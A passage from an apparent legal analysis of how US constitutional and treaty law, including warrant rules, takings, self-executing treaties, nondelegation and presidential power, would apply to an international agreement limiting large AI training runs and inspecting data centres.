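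The Senate addressed most of the concern about warrantless inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its 1997 resolution of consent, which passed 74 to 26 with 28 conditions. Condition 28 required the president to certify that if an owner refused entry, the government would first get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which still opposed the treaty, credited the change to Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms. President Clinton promised to carry out the conditions, but said in a statement printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997) that a condition could not alter the Constitution's division of authority.

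### A refused inspection, step by step

Congress wrote the Senate's rule into the 1998 implementing statute, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Suppose another country accuses an American chemical plant of making a banned weapon, and the owner does not want inspectors inside.

1. The accusing country names the site and gives its reasons to the OPCW, which tells the US government where the site is at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
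2. The government notifies the owner and passes on the evidence or reasons that the accusing country supplied.
3. The government asks for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason."
4. The government asks a federal judge for a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause to believe that someone has violated the statute. The owner normally takes no part in the hearing.
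5. If the judge agrees, the warrant lists the areas, documents and computers that the team may examine and names the inspectors. Anyone who wilfully obstructs them after that breaks the law.
6. If the judge refuses, the inspectors stay out of the buildings. The convention lets them take air and soil samples around the perimeter, and the United States must try to clear up the suspicion in some other way.

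A routine inspection differs at step 4. The government files a sworn statement that the convention is in force, that the plant must report its activities, and that the OPCW followed the agreed selection procedure. For most types of plant, it must also swear that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly. A plant can avoid some of this by negotiating a facility agreement in advance, whose terms replace the standard procedures.

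A routine inspection of a data centre could proceed in almost the same way. A challenge inspection would be harder. If China claimed that a Californian developer had secretly exceeded 10^26 operations, a judge would want to know how the Chinese government knew, and an intelligence service might not be willing to explain. Power bills that matched a run of that size would make a much stronger application than an unsupported accusation. An AI agreement would do better to rely on frequent routine inspections, which need no suspicion, and keep challenge inspections for cases with solid evidence.

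The timetable is also too slow for AI. Under the convention, the host country may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to admit them to the site, partly to leave time for negotiation. With the minimum notice, that makes five days. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, more than three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Chemical inspectors guard against removal by watching the vehicles that leave the site, but someone could copy a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, over a 10-gigabit line in about 27 minutes. An AI agreement would need a right to freeze the relevant computers and logs while the government applied for a warrant. The Court has allowed the police to hold evidence briefly for this purpose, and Sotomayor proposed the same for hotel registers in *Patel*.

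### Nuclear inspections

The United States also accepts inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept these inspections, but the United States volunteered, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. In 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol giving the agency wider access, and the protocol took effect in January 2009 after Congress passed an implementing statute.

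| | Chemical Weapons Convention | US Additional Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner refuses a routine visit | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Another country makes an accusation | Criminal warrant with probable cause | No equivalent procedure |
| Very short notice | No special rule | On two hours' notice, entry without a warrant if the Fourth Amendment allows it |
| National security | The 1998 statute lets the president refuse an inspection | The protocol itself lets the United States exclude sites and activities |

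The last row matters most for an AI agreement. The protocol lets the United States keep inspectors away from sensitive sites because the other side accepted that exclusion in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country protect secrets during an inspection, for example by covering equipment, but gives it no general right to refuse inspections. A president who used the power in the 1998 statute could therefore comply with U.S. law and still violate the convention.

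An AI agreement between the United States and China could hardly copy the nuclear exclusion. Clause 3 would be meant to check the most capable developers, some of which also work for the military. If either government could exempt any data centre that handled defence work, a developer could move a prohibited run there.

### What the government may take if it pays

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches even if the government compensates the people searched. The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation," so it could in principle confiscate every AI chip in the country.

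Under *Reid*, the government can take property to honour an agreement, but it cannot use the agreement to avoid paying compensation. The Court of Claims had reached the same result two years earlier in *Seery v. United States* (1955). The American army had used the Austrian country house of the soprano Maria Jeritza, an American citizen, as an officers' club, and the United States later made an agreement with Austria that was supposed to settle such claims. The court ruled that an executive agreement could not destroy her right to compensation.

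Trade secrets can be property too. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data for its pesticides, which it gave to the government in order to sell them. Federal law later allowed officials to publish much of that data. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

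- From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so publishing data from those years could be a taking that required payment.
- After 1978 the statute warned companies that officials might publish, so a company that still applied for approval had accepted the bargain.
- Before 1972 the statute promised nothing, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

Under this reasoning, Congress could make publishing test results a condition of releasing a model, as clause 2 requires, as long as the rule applied only to results submitted after it took effect. The developer might still object on free-speech grounds, but its claim to compensation would be weak.

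Two decisions since *Monsanto* make that less certain. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which officials could then publish. The judges did not accept permission to sell cigarettes as a fair exchange for the recipes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court likewise refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit from the government. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information about their dangers. A developer would compare its model to raisins, and the government would compare it to pesticides. The government has the better argument for safety test results. Its argument for training methods is much weaker, because disclosing them would show competitors how to build the model but reveal little to the public about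 its risks.

### When inspectors leak

The liability provision of the 1998 statute, also in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets a company sue the United States if an international inspector's act, such as passing on a trade secret, causes a taking. The statute treats the inspector's act as one that the United States performed for a public purpose, and the government cannot claim immunity.

Once the company presents enough evidence that an inspector's conduct led to the disclosure or theft of its information, the government has to disprove the claim. Shifting the burden this way would help an AI developer, because methods also spread when employees change jobs, and a company could rarely prove how a secret got out. The court may also consider whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

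The statute also makes unauthorised disclosure punishable by up to five years in prison, including for the OPCW's own staff. Because international officials usually have legal immunity, the Senate told the president to withhold half of the annual American contribution if the organisation refused to waive that immunity after a damaging leak. A foreign inspector whose actions make the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, including an asset freeze.

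Compensation would arrive late, because a company has to give the government a year's notice before it files a large claim, and during that year the government seeks redress through diplomacy. A developer with a six-month lead over its competitors would lose it before it could file.

### Entering, installing and confiscating

Companies might also argue that inspectors' visits are themselves a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six Supreme Court justices held that California had to pay farmers for letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, because the rule took the farmers' right to keep people out. Chief Justice Roberts added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. The government can require access as a condition of a permit if the access relates to the risk that the permit covers. Clause 3 should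 fit within that exception if Congress attaches inspections to a licence for large training runs. The clause would be easier to challenge if it also let inspectors enter data centres that couldn't be used for such a run.

Permanent equipment needs more care because installing it can be a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that installing a small cable-television box on a New York apartment building was a taking because the box occupied the owner's property indefinitely. Compensation can be very small, and New York had set the usual payment at one dollar. Cameras in a data centre might cost the government similarly little, or nothing if they were a licence condition.

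Confiscating chips would be expensive because the government must pay for goods it takes, just as it pays for land. Eight justices held this in *Horne*, which concerned a programme that supported raisin prices by requiring growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one season. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and were fined about $680,000, most of it for the value of the raisins. If an AI agreement required the United States to collect the 20,000 chips in the example, the starting point for compensation would be their market value of more than $600 million.

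The government usually owes owners no compensation for limiting how they use their chips. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers that people already owned, because the owners could still keep and display them. Clause 1 lets a developer use its chips for smaller runs or for serving customers, so a claim for compensation would probably fail. Even a ban on possession might not require payment. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a compensation claim over Maryland's ban on devices that make guns fire faster, reasoning that the state had not taken the devices for itself.

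MIRI's proposal to move clusters into monitored facilities falls between these cases. The owner would keep title to the chips and could still use them, but someone else would control the building. A court would have to decide whether this was a restriction on use, as with the feathers, or a seizure, as with the raisins. The answer would probably depend on how much practical control the owner kept.

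The order of events could also affect how much the government owes. If Congress first banned large runs and then confiscated the chips, the government might argue that the ban had already lowered their value. Courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the project for which the property is taken, so the owner would argue that the ban and the confiscation were one project. A developer that broke clause 1 would be in a much weaker position, because the government can often seize property used in a crime without paying for it.

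### What AI inspectors would need to see

Chemical inspectors can often do their job without learning much about a company's business. They can test a sample only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals, and the convention lets the host cover equipment and log off computers before they enter. The 1998 statute also bars them from research data unless the convention requires access. Evidence that a developer had violated an AI agreement would be on the computers, and much of it would be research data.

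Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how governments could locate AI chips, show that known chips were not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that a test used the right model. They thought giving inspectors physical access could often substitute for technical methods that did not yet exist. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten methods and sorted them by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. The constitutional requirements for these methods vary just as widely.

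| What inspectors would use | What it would show | What the US government would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite photographs | Undeclared data centres | Usually nothing |
| Power, customs and purchase records | Size and rough level of use | A subpoena to the supplier or bank |
| Chip counts | Whether declared chips are present | Consent or an administrative warrant |
| Permanent cameras | Whether chips leave | A licence condition, or a small payment |
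| Workload logs and code | How much computation each run used | A reporting law or a warrant, with protection for secrets |
| Interviews with staff | Undeclared projects | Willing employees, who may refuse to incriminate themselves |

The Fourth Amendment does not restrain foreign governments, so they can observe American sites by satellite without a warrant. The American government can also conduct some aerial surveillance without one. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that photographing a chemical plant from an aircraft was not a search, though it suggested that using more advanced sensors might be. These might include heat sensors, which Wasil and colleagues consider promising for finding hidden data centres. In 2001 the Court required a warrant to use a heat sensor on a private home, but it has not decided how that rule applies to commercial buildings.

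Workload records would cause the most conflict, but inspectors would need them to tell a lawful run from a prohibited one on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator records what its chips did, inspectors check part of the record, and the operator shows that the unchecked time was too short for a violation.

A stricter compute threshold requires a much more intrusive search. Over 90 days, a cluster of 20,000 chips provides 43.2 million chip-hours. Even at full rated speed, the chips would need about 27.8 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, so inspectors could rule out a prohibited run on that cluster by verifying 36% of its chip-hours. If the ceiling were 10^24, as in MIRI's draft, a violation would need only about 278,000 chip-hours, and inspectors would have to verify more than 99%. This calculation assumes that the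 run used one cluster, but Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread a run across many small sites.

Inspectors might check a record by repeating part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. They would need some of the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The Senate faced a similar problem with chemical samples and made the president certify that none would leave the country for analysis. If Congress adopted the same rule for AI, the Chinese government would have to trust a data centre on American soil.

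Better hardware could make searches less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart discuss attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared workload without showing the contents to anyone. They estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips, although most of the methods they reviewed needed years of further work. An order to install these processors would raise the *Loretto* problem if the government or the international body owned them. The Court left open whether the result would differ if the building's owner owned the cable box, so Congress would have a stronger legal position if it required developers to buy and own the processors, much as it requires carmakers to install seat belts.

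## When a treaty binds a company without a new statute

A developer needs to invoke the Bill of Rights only against a rule that has legal force in the United States, and courts cannot enforce many ratified treaties until Congress acts. Some treaties bind companies without a new statute. The Warsaw Convention made airlines liable for injuries during boarding, and Congress had passed no statute to carry it out. In *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), a federal appeals court held the airline liable under the convention after terrorists attacked passengers waiting to board a flight at Athens airport in 1973. An AI treaty could also bind developers directly, but the published drafts would not.

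### From Spanish land grants to a Texas death sentence

The idea of a self-executing treaty goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), in which two men claimed land under a Spanish grant. They relied on an 1819 treaty with Spain, under which such grants "shall be ratified and confirmed." Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that courts must apply a treaty that operates without further legislation. But he read these words as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants later, which it had not done. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Supreme Court considered the Spanish text, under which the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed," and concluded that the treaty itself had confirmed them.

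The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Texas sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for taking part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they did not. He first raised this violation after his appeal had failed, and the Texas courts ruled that he was too late.

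Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, regardless of state deadlines. Medellín asked the Texas courts to apply that judgment as federal law. President George W. Bush also told the state courts to comply, which raised a separate question about presidential power.

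Nobody disputed that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but the Court held six to three that Texas did not have to apply it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, relied mainly on the wording of the treaties. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, and contrasted it with words such as "shall" or "must." The Charter's only remedy for a country that disobeys is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that this veto would be pointless if American courts enforced ICJ judgments automatically. He added that Medellín had not identified a single country that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its own courts.

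Justice John Paul Stevens found the wording less clear but agreed with the result. He urged Texas to comply voluntarily. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in a dissent that Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, thought the majority was looking for language on self-execution that treaties rarely contain. Negotiators have little reason to include it because countries have different rules on whether a treaty needs a statute. Britain almost always requires an act of Parliament, while courts in some other countries apply treaties directly. Breyer would have considered the provision's subject, how definite a standard it set, and whether judges could apply it without intruding on politics. He would have enforced the ICJ's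 judgment because reviewing a criminal conviction is ordinary work for a judge. Roberts objected that under such a test senators could never be sure what they were voting for.

Breyer has some support in the text of the Constitution, since the Supremacy Clause covers "all Treaties." David Sloss made that argument in a debate on the case, published in Cruz, Sloss and colleagues' *Medellin v. Texas, Part I*. Later, in *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, Sloss (2012) argued that courts were confusing what a treaty requires of the United States, which is a matter of international law, with which American institution must carry it out, which depends on the Constitution and federal statutes. He calls the treaty makers' intent on the second question fictitious. Courts still follow *Medellin*, but Sloss's approach would often give the same answer for an AI treaty, because the Constitution reserves some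 of the necessary steps to Congress.

### Which AI clauses could have direct force

MIRI's draft obliges governments not to permit training above its ceiling, and to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions. A judge could hardly apply a promise "not to permit" training to a company, because the government could keep that promise in several ways, such as licensing, fining developers or controlling chips. The wording resembles "undertakes to comply," so these provisions would need an implementing statute. Until Congress passed one, a developer could exceed the ceiling without breaking American law, although the United States would be violating the treaty.

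Clause 1 of the sample agreement states that "no one may carry out" a training run above 10^26 operations. A court might find this clause self-executing because it is addressed to developers, much as the Warsaw Convention was addressed to airlines, and sets a numerical limit that a judge could apply. The government could then ask a judge to stop a run above that limit. In *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925), which rested partly on a treaty with Britain, the Supreme Court said that the Attorney General needed no statute to sue Chicago's sanitary district for taking too much water from Lake Michigan. A competitor or a worried citizen would have more difficulty suing, because courts presume that even self-executing treaties do not let private parties sue.

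However, no one could be imprisoned under Clause 1 alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts have said that a treaty cannot create a crime, spend federal money or raise taxes without an act of Congress, though the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on this. The reason is clearest for money, because the Constitution forbids any withdrawal from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law and requires revenue bills to start in the House of Representatives. In *The Over the Top* (1925), a smuggling case, a federal judge remarked that past treaties had been "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury." For crimes, the argument is that the president and the Senate should not be able to imprison people without the House's agreement.

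The House claimed a role in carrying out treaties as early as 1796, when the Jay Treaty with Britain needed funding. Alexander Hamilton argued that the House was obliged to provide the money, but James Madison thought it was free to refuse. The House approved the money by 51 votes to 48, and no court has decided who was right. An AI treaty could win 67 votes in the Senate and still fail to bind developers if the House refused to pass the implementing statute.

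The Senate can also remove the doubt about clause 1 by declaring, when it consents to a treaty, that the treaty is not self-executing. It did this for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and courts follow such declarations. It would probably do the same for an AI treaty, since many senators would want Congress to write the penalties and exemptions.

### Later statutes and withdrawal

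When a statute and a self-executing treaty provision conflict, the later one prevails. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Coast Guard had seized a British ship, the *Mazel Tov*, 11.5 miles off Massachusetts during Prohibition. A 1922 statute allowed officers to board ships within 12 miles of the coast, but a 1924 treaty with Britain limited seizures to within an hour's sailing distance, and the ship could travel at most ten miles in an hour. The Supreme Court held that the treaty had narrowed the statute. Congress re-enacted the statute in 1930, but the Court decided that this did not cancel the treaty because Congress had not clearly expressed that intention.

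If clause 1 were self-executing, a later Congress could cancel its domestic effect by passing a law that clearly allowed larger training runs. Developers could then train above the limit, but the United States would still be responsible to its treaty partners. A vague statement in a budget bill about supporting American AI would probably not be enough. Treaty provisions that are not self-executing cannot displace even an earlier statute.

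Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one such withdrawal without deciding whether it was lawful. If a president withdrew from an AI treaty, its self-executing provisions would lose their force, but an implementing statute would remain because only Congress can repeal a statute. Developers would still have to obey a 10^26 limit that no longer bound their foreign competitors. They could not argue that the statute had lost its constitutional basis, because the commerce power supports the limit.

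Congress can keep an implementing statute from outlasting its treaty by setting when the statute expires. Parts of the chemical weapons statute already depend on the convention, since an official applying for a routine warrant must swear that the convention is in force. MIRI's draft treaty would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and during that time the departing country would have to cooperate with steps to keep it from retaining the capacity to build superintelligence. A statute that expired on the day the president gave notice would break that promise, so it should expire when the withdrawal takes effect.

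### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets general aims and leaves the means to governments. Each party must "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to it. An American court applying *Medellin* would almost certainly conclude that this wording imposes no duties on companies.

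The convention is even more flexible about private companies. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) requires governments to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, a government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It then declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to those companies or take other measures. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

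By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through its AI Act. Norway also chose to apply them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three member countries must still ratify.

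The United States signed the convention on September 5, 2024, but has not ratified it or declared how it would deal with private companies. If it ratified, it could choose "other measures" and rely on existing laws. The convention also exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would hardly apply to the 20,000-chip training run. A developer in California has no obligations under the convention today, and ratification alone would not change that.

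### What Congress would have to write

An implementing statute for the sample agreement would have to define a training run, including whether post-training counts. It would also have to provide for penalties, warrants for inspectors, an agency to license runs, and a way for developers to challenge decisions in court. Two recent proposals show different approaches Congress could take, although neither would implement a treaty.

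In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, the magazine Reason reported in November. The new department could serve as the domestic agency that MIRI's draft requires. But Congress would need to add a compute threshold to carry out clause 1, because an inspector can measure operations during a training run, while a model's traits may not be apparent until after training.

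Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a much milder bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the bill could not carry out clause 1, which bans a training run because of its size even if nobody can prove that the model would be dangerous. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will reword that provision.

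### When the international body lowers the limit

Suppose Congress has enacted clause 1. In the first week of the 20,000-chip run, the international body lowers the threshold under clause 5 from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The run needs about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, so it now violates the agreement. Whether it also violates American law depends on the statute, and the closest precedent is a case about a pesticide.

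The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 metric tons for American critical uses. Up to 7,659 tons could come from new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that governments should take account of available stocks before allowing new production. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless authorised the full 7,659 tons, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole critical-use allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the protocol and therefore the parties' decisions.

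In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the environmental group. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not law that a federal court could enforce. If they were, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed the treaty to change without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid deciding whether that would be constitutional, he read the protocol and the Clean Air Act as creating a continuing political commitment. He compared the decisions to a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit that members of a fuel-saving treaty agreed on after joining it, and wrote that nobody would think American drivers had a new law to obey.

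Commentators disagreed about how far the ruling went. One post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006), called it potentially important. Another, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. A treaty body's decision can bind the United States internationally even if no American court will enforce it, so the judges did not need to call the decisions merely political. Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He thought the parties had filled a gap in the protocol, which was silent on the conditions for critical uses, instead of interpreting an unclear term.

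Clause 5 would be harder to treat as a political commitment because it expressly lets the body change the limit. But the constitutional problem would remain, so a court would look for a way to avoid it. If the statute merely banned runs above "the limit in the agreement," a judge would probably read that as the limit in force when Congress acted. The developer could then lawfully finish the run, but the United States would be in breach of the agreement.

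The body could have more influence by interpreting the agreement than by changing it. If it ruled that "training run" had always included post-training, an American judge could give weight to that ruling, but would still decide what it meant in American law. The D.C. Circuit accepted that later decisions can help clarify unclear treaty terms, and Edwards cited the Athens airport case, where the court used a later agreement among airlines to interpret the Warsaw Convention.

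If an American agency ignored the lower threshold, anyone challenging it in court would have to show a personal injury. In the methyl bromide case, experts estimated that the rule would give a person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. The judges inferred from this that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer. An AI safety organisation would struggle to produce comparable figures for the risk from one training run.

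### Can Congress hand over the decision?

Congress could write the statute so that every new threshold became law at once. Under the nondelegation doctrine, though, Congress may let others fill in the details only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court last struck down statutes on this ground in the 1930s. One of those statutes, at issue in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors.

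The Supreme Court confirmed the lenient approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Federal law makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, schools and others. A private company estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses that estimate to set the companies' contribution rate. Six justices upheld the system because Congress had set limits on the fund and the private company only advised the commission. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added in a separate opinion that the doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, because the president has powers of his own there.

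The decision would help Congress if an American official set the threshold on the international body's advice. It gives much less support to clause 5, under which the body decides and the American government has no veto. Clause 5 also gives the body no guiding principle, though Congress could supply one, for example by allowing only reductions needed to keep AI systems under human control. Kavanaugh's point would help a president who lowered the threshold, but a foreign official does not have the president's constitutional powers.

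The Lacey Act is a good example for supporters of international delegation. It makes it a crime to import wildlife taken in violation of foreign law. Foreign governments can change those laws at any time, and federal appeals courts have rejected the claim that the act delegates power to them. Clause 5's delegation is harder to defend because it would let outsiders write the rule for what a company does in California, whereas the Lacey Act deals with animals taken under another country's jurisdiction.

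If the Constitution's rules on making law are among the restraints Justice Black described in *Reid*, Congress could not justify an invalid delegation by saying the agreement required it. The Court has not decided whether Congress can give an international body power to make rules for Americans.

### Inspectors as federal officers

The Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint important federal officers with the Senate's consent, and lets Congress allow the president alone, the courts or department heads to appoint lesser ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court said that anyone who exercises significant authority under American law is an officer of the United States. John Yoo argued in 1998 that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention would exercise such authority without being appointed this way. He was concerned that voters cannot hold an official responsible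 if no elected American chose that person.

One reply is that international inspectors hold no American office, so the Appointments Clause does not apply to them. That reply seems weak, because Congress could then avoid the clause by giving federal power to outsiders. A better reply is that chemical weapons inspectors only gather facts, while American officials obtain the warrants and bring any charges. The inspectors in clause 5 do more, because large training runs need their approval. If their refusal made a run illegal, Yoo's argument would be much stronger against clause 5 than it was against the chemical weapons inspectors.

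NAFTA raised a similar problem by letting panels of American and foreign experts replace American courts in reviewing certain import duties. Opponents challenged the panels under the Appointments Clause, but the courts dismissed the cases without deciding the question. Congress had provided that, if a court held the arrangement unconstitutional, the president could accept a panel's decision on behalf of the United States. An AI statute could include a similar fallback.

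### When a foreign inspector refuses

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process, so a developer must first show that it has a liberty or property interest at stake. A developer that has only applied for approval may have no such interest if the statute lets officials refuse for any reason. It does have a right to approval if the statute requires officials to grant it once the developer meets listed conditions. A company has the strongest claim if it has begun an approved training run and must leave a $600 million cluster idle.

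Courts decide what process a company is due by weighing its interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for acting quickly. Due process still applies when national security is at stake. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, and the president ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

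A foreign inspector's veto also raises the problem of bias. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), a charity needed its neighbours' consent to build a larger home for elderly poor people. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the neighbours could refuse out of selfishness or caprice, and nobody could review their decision. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), it agreed with a lower court that a board of independent optometrists had too strong a financial interest to hear charges against optometrists who worked for a rival chain. Under MIRI's draft, both American and Chinese inspectors must approve a run above 10^22 operations. An American developer could argue that the Chinese inspector represents a government that wants its own companies to outcompete American ones.

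The government would reply that mutual vetoes are the purpose of the agreement, and that each side's fear of retaliation discourages unfair refusals. But a developer whose run has stopped gains nothing when an inspector later refuses a run in Shanghai. The safest solution is to treat the inspector's refusal as an objection that an American official must consider and answer with reasons by a fixed date. The company could then appeal to a federal court. Other governments may dislike this, because their inspectors' refusals would no longer be final. They would still have some protection, since the United States could be in breach of the agreement if it overruled a justified objection.

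### Ways to write clause 5

Congress has found workable ways to tie American law to treaties that change. After the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1997 to end methyl bromide production by 2005, Congress told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998." The Clean Air Act also requires the EPA to speed up its own schedules by regulation if the parties adopt faster ones. When an international drug treaty requires controls on a substance, federal law requires the Attorney General to place it, by order, under the American schedule that best meets the obligation.

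| How the statute sets the limit | What happens when the body chooses 10^25 | Constitutional risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed figure of 10^26 | Nothing, until Congress amends the statute | Very low |
| The agreement's limit on a stated date | Nothing, until Congress changes the date | Very low |
| An American agency must consider the new limit and issue a rule | The limit changes when the rule takes effect | Low |
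| The new limit applies unless an American official rejects it within a set time | The limit changes when the time runs out | Moderate |
| The new limit applies at once | The limit changes immediately | High |

Agency rulemaking is the safest way to keep up with the body's decisions, but it can be slow. The EPA issued its methyl bromide rule nine months after the parties' March 2004 decision. At that speed, a threshold lowered in the first week of a 90-day training run would become American law about six months after the run ended. The emergency changes in MIRI's draft last only thirty days and would expire long before an ordinary rule was ready. Congress could let the agency issue a temporary rule immediately and hear objections afterwards. Federal law already exempts foreign affairs functions from the usual public comment period.

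The statute should also deal with training runs already under way. The Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were lawful when done, so the government could not prosecute the developer for the first two weeks of training. It could punish the developer for continuing past 10^25 operations after the new limit took effect, if the developer had fair notice. A short grace period would let the company save the partly trained model and shut the run down in an orderly way.

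## Agreements the president makes alone

*Reid* covers executive agreements as well as treaties, but a company challenging an executive agreement might not need *Reid*. Suppose a president signed the sample agreement without a vote in either house and then ordered a Californian developer to stop a training run. The developer could object that the president had no authority to give that order, even if it violated nothing in the Bill of Rights. The justices in *Reid* didn't have to decide whether a president could have ordered Clarice Covert's court-martial alone, because Congress had authorized it by statute. Courts would judge the developer's objection mainly by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 case about steel mills.

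### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Harry Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute allowed this. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled for the steel companies by six votes to three. Justice Black, who wrote the lead opinion in *Reid* five years later, reasoned that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

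Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which measures a president's power by what Congress has done.

- When Congress has authorised the action, the president has all the power that the Constitution gives the office plus whatever Congress can delegate. The action fails only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight," and the result may depend on events and on whether Congress has tolerated similar acts.
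- When the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb." The president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group. He also thought it would be alarming if a president could gain control over the country's internal affairs by sending troops abroad. An agreement with a foreign government is another commitment that a president can make alone, and Jackson, like Black in *Reid*, refused to let a president's dealings abroad enlarge federal power at home.

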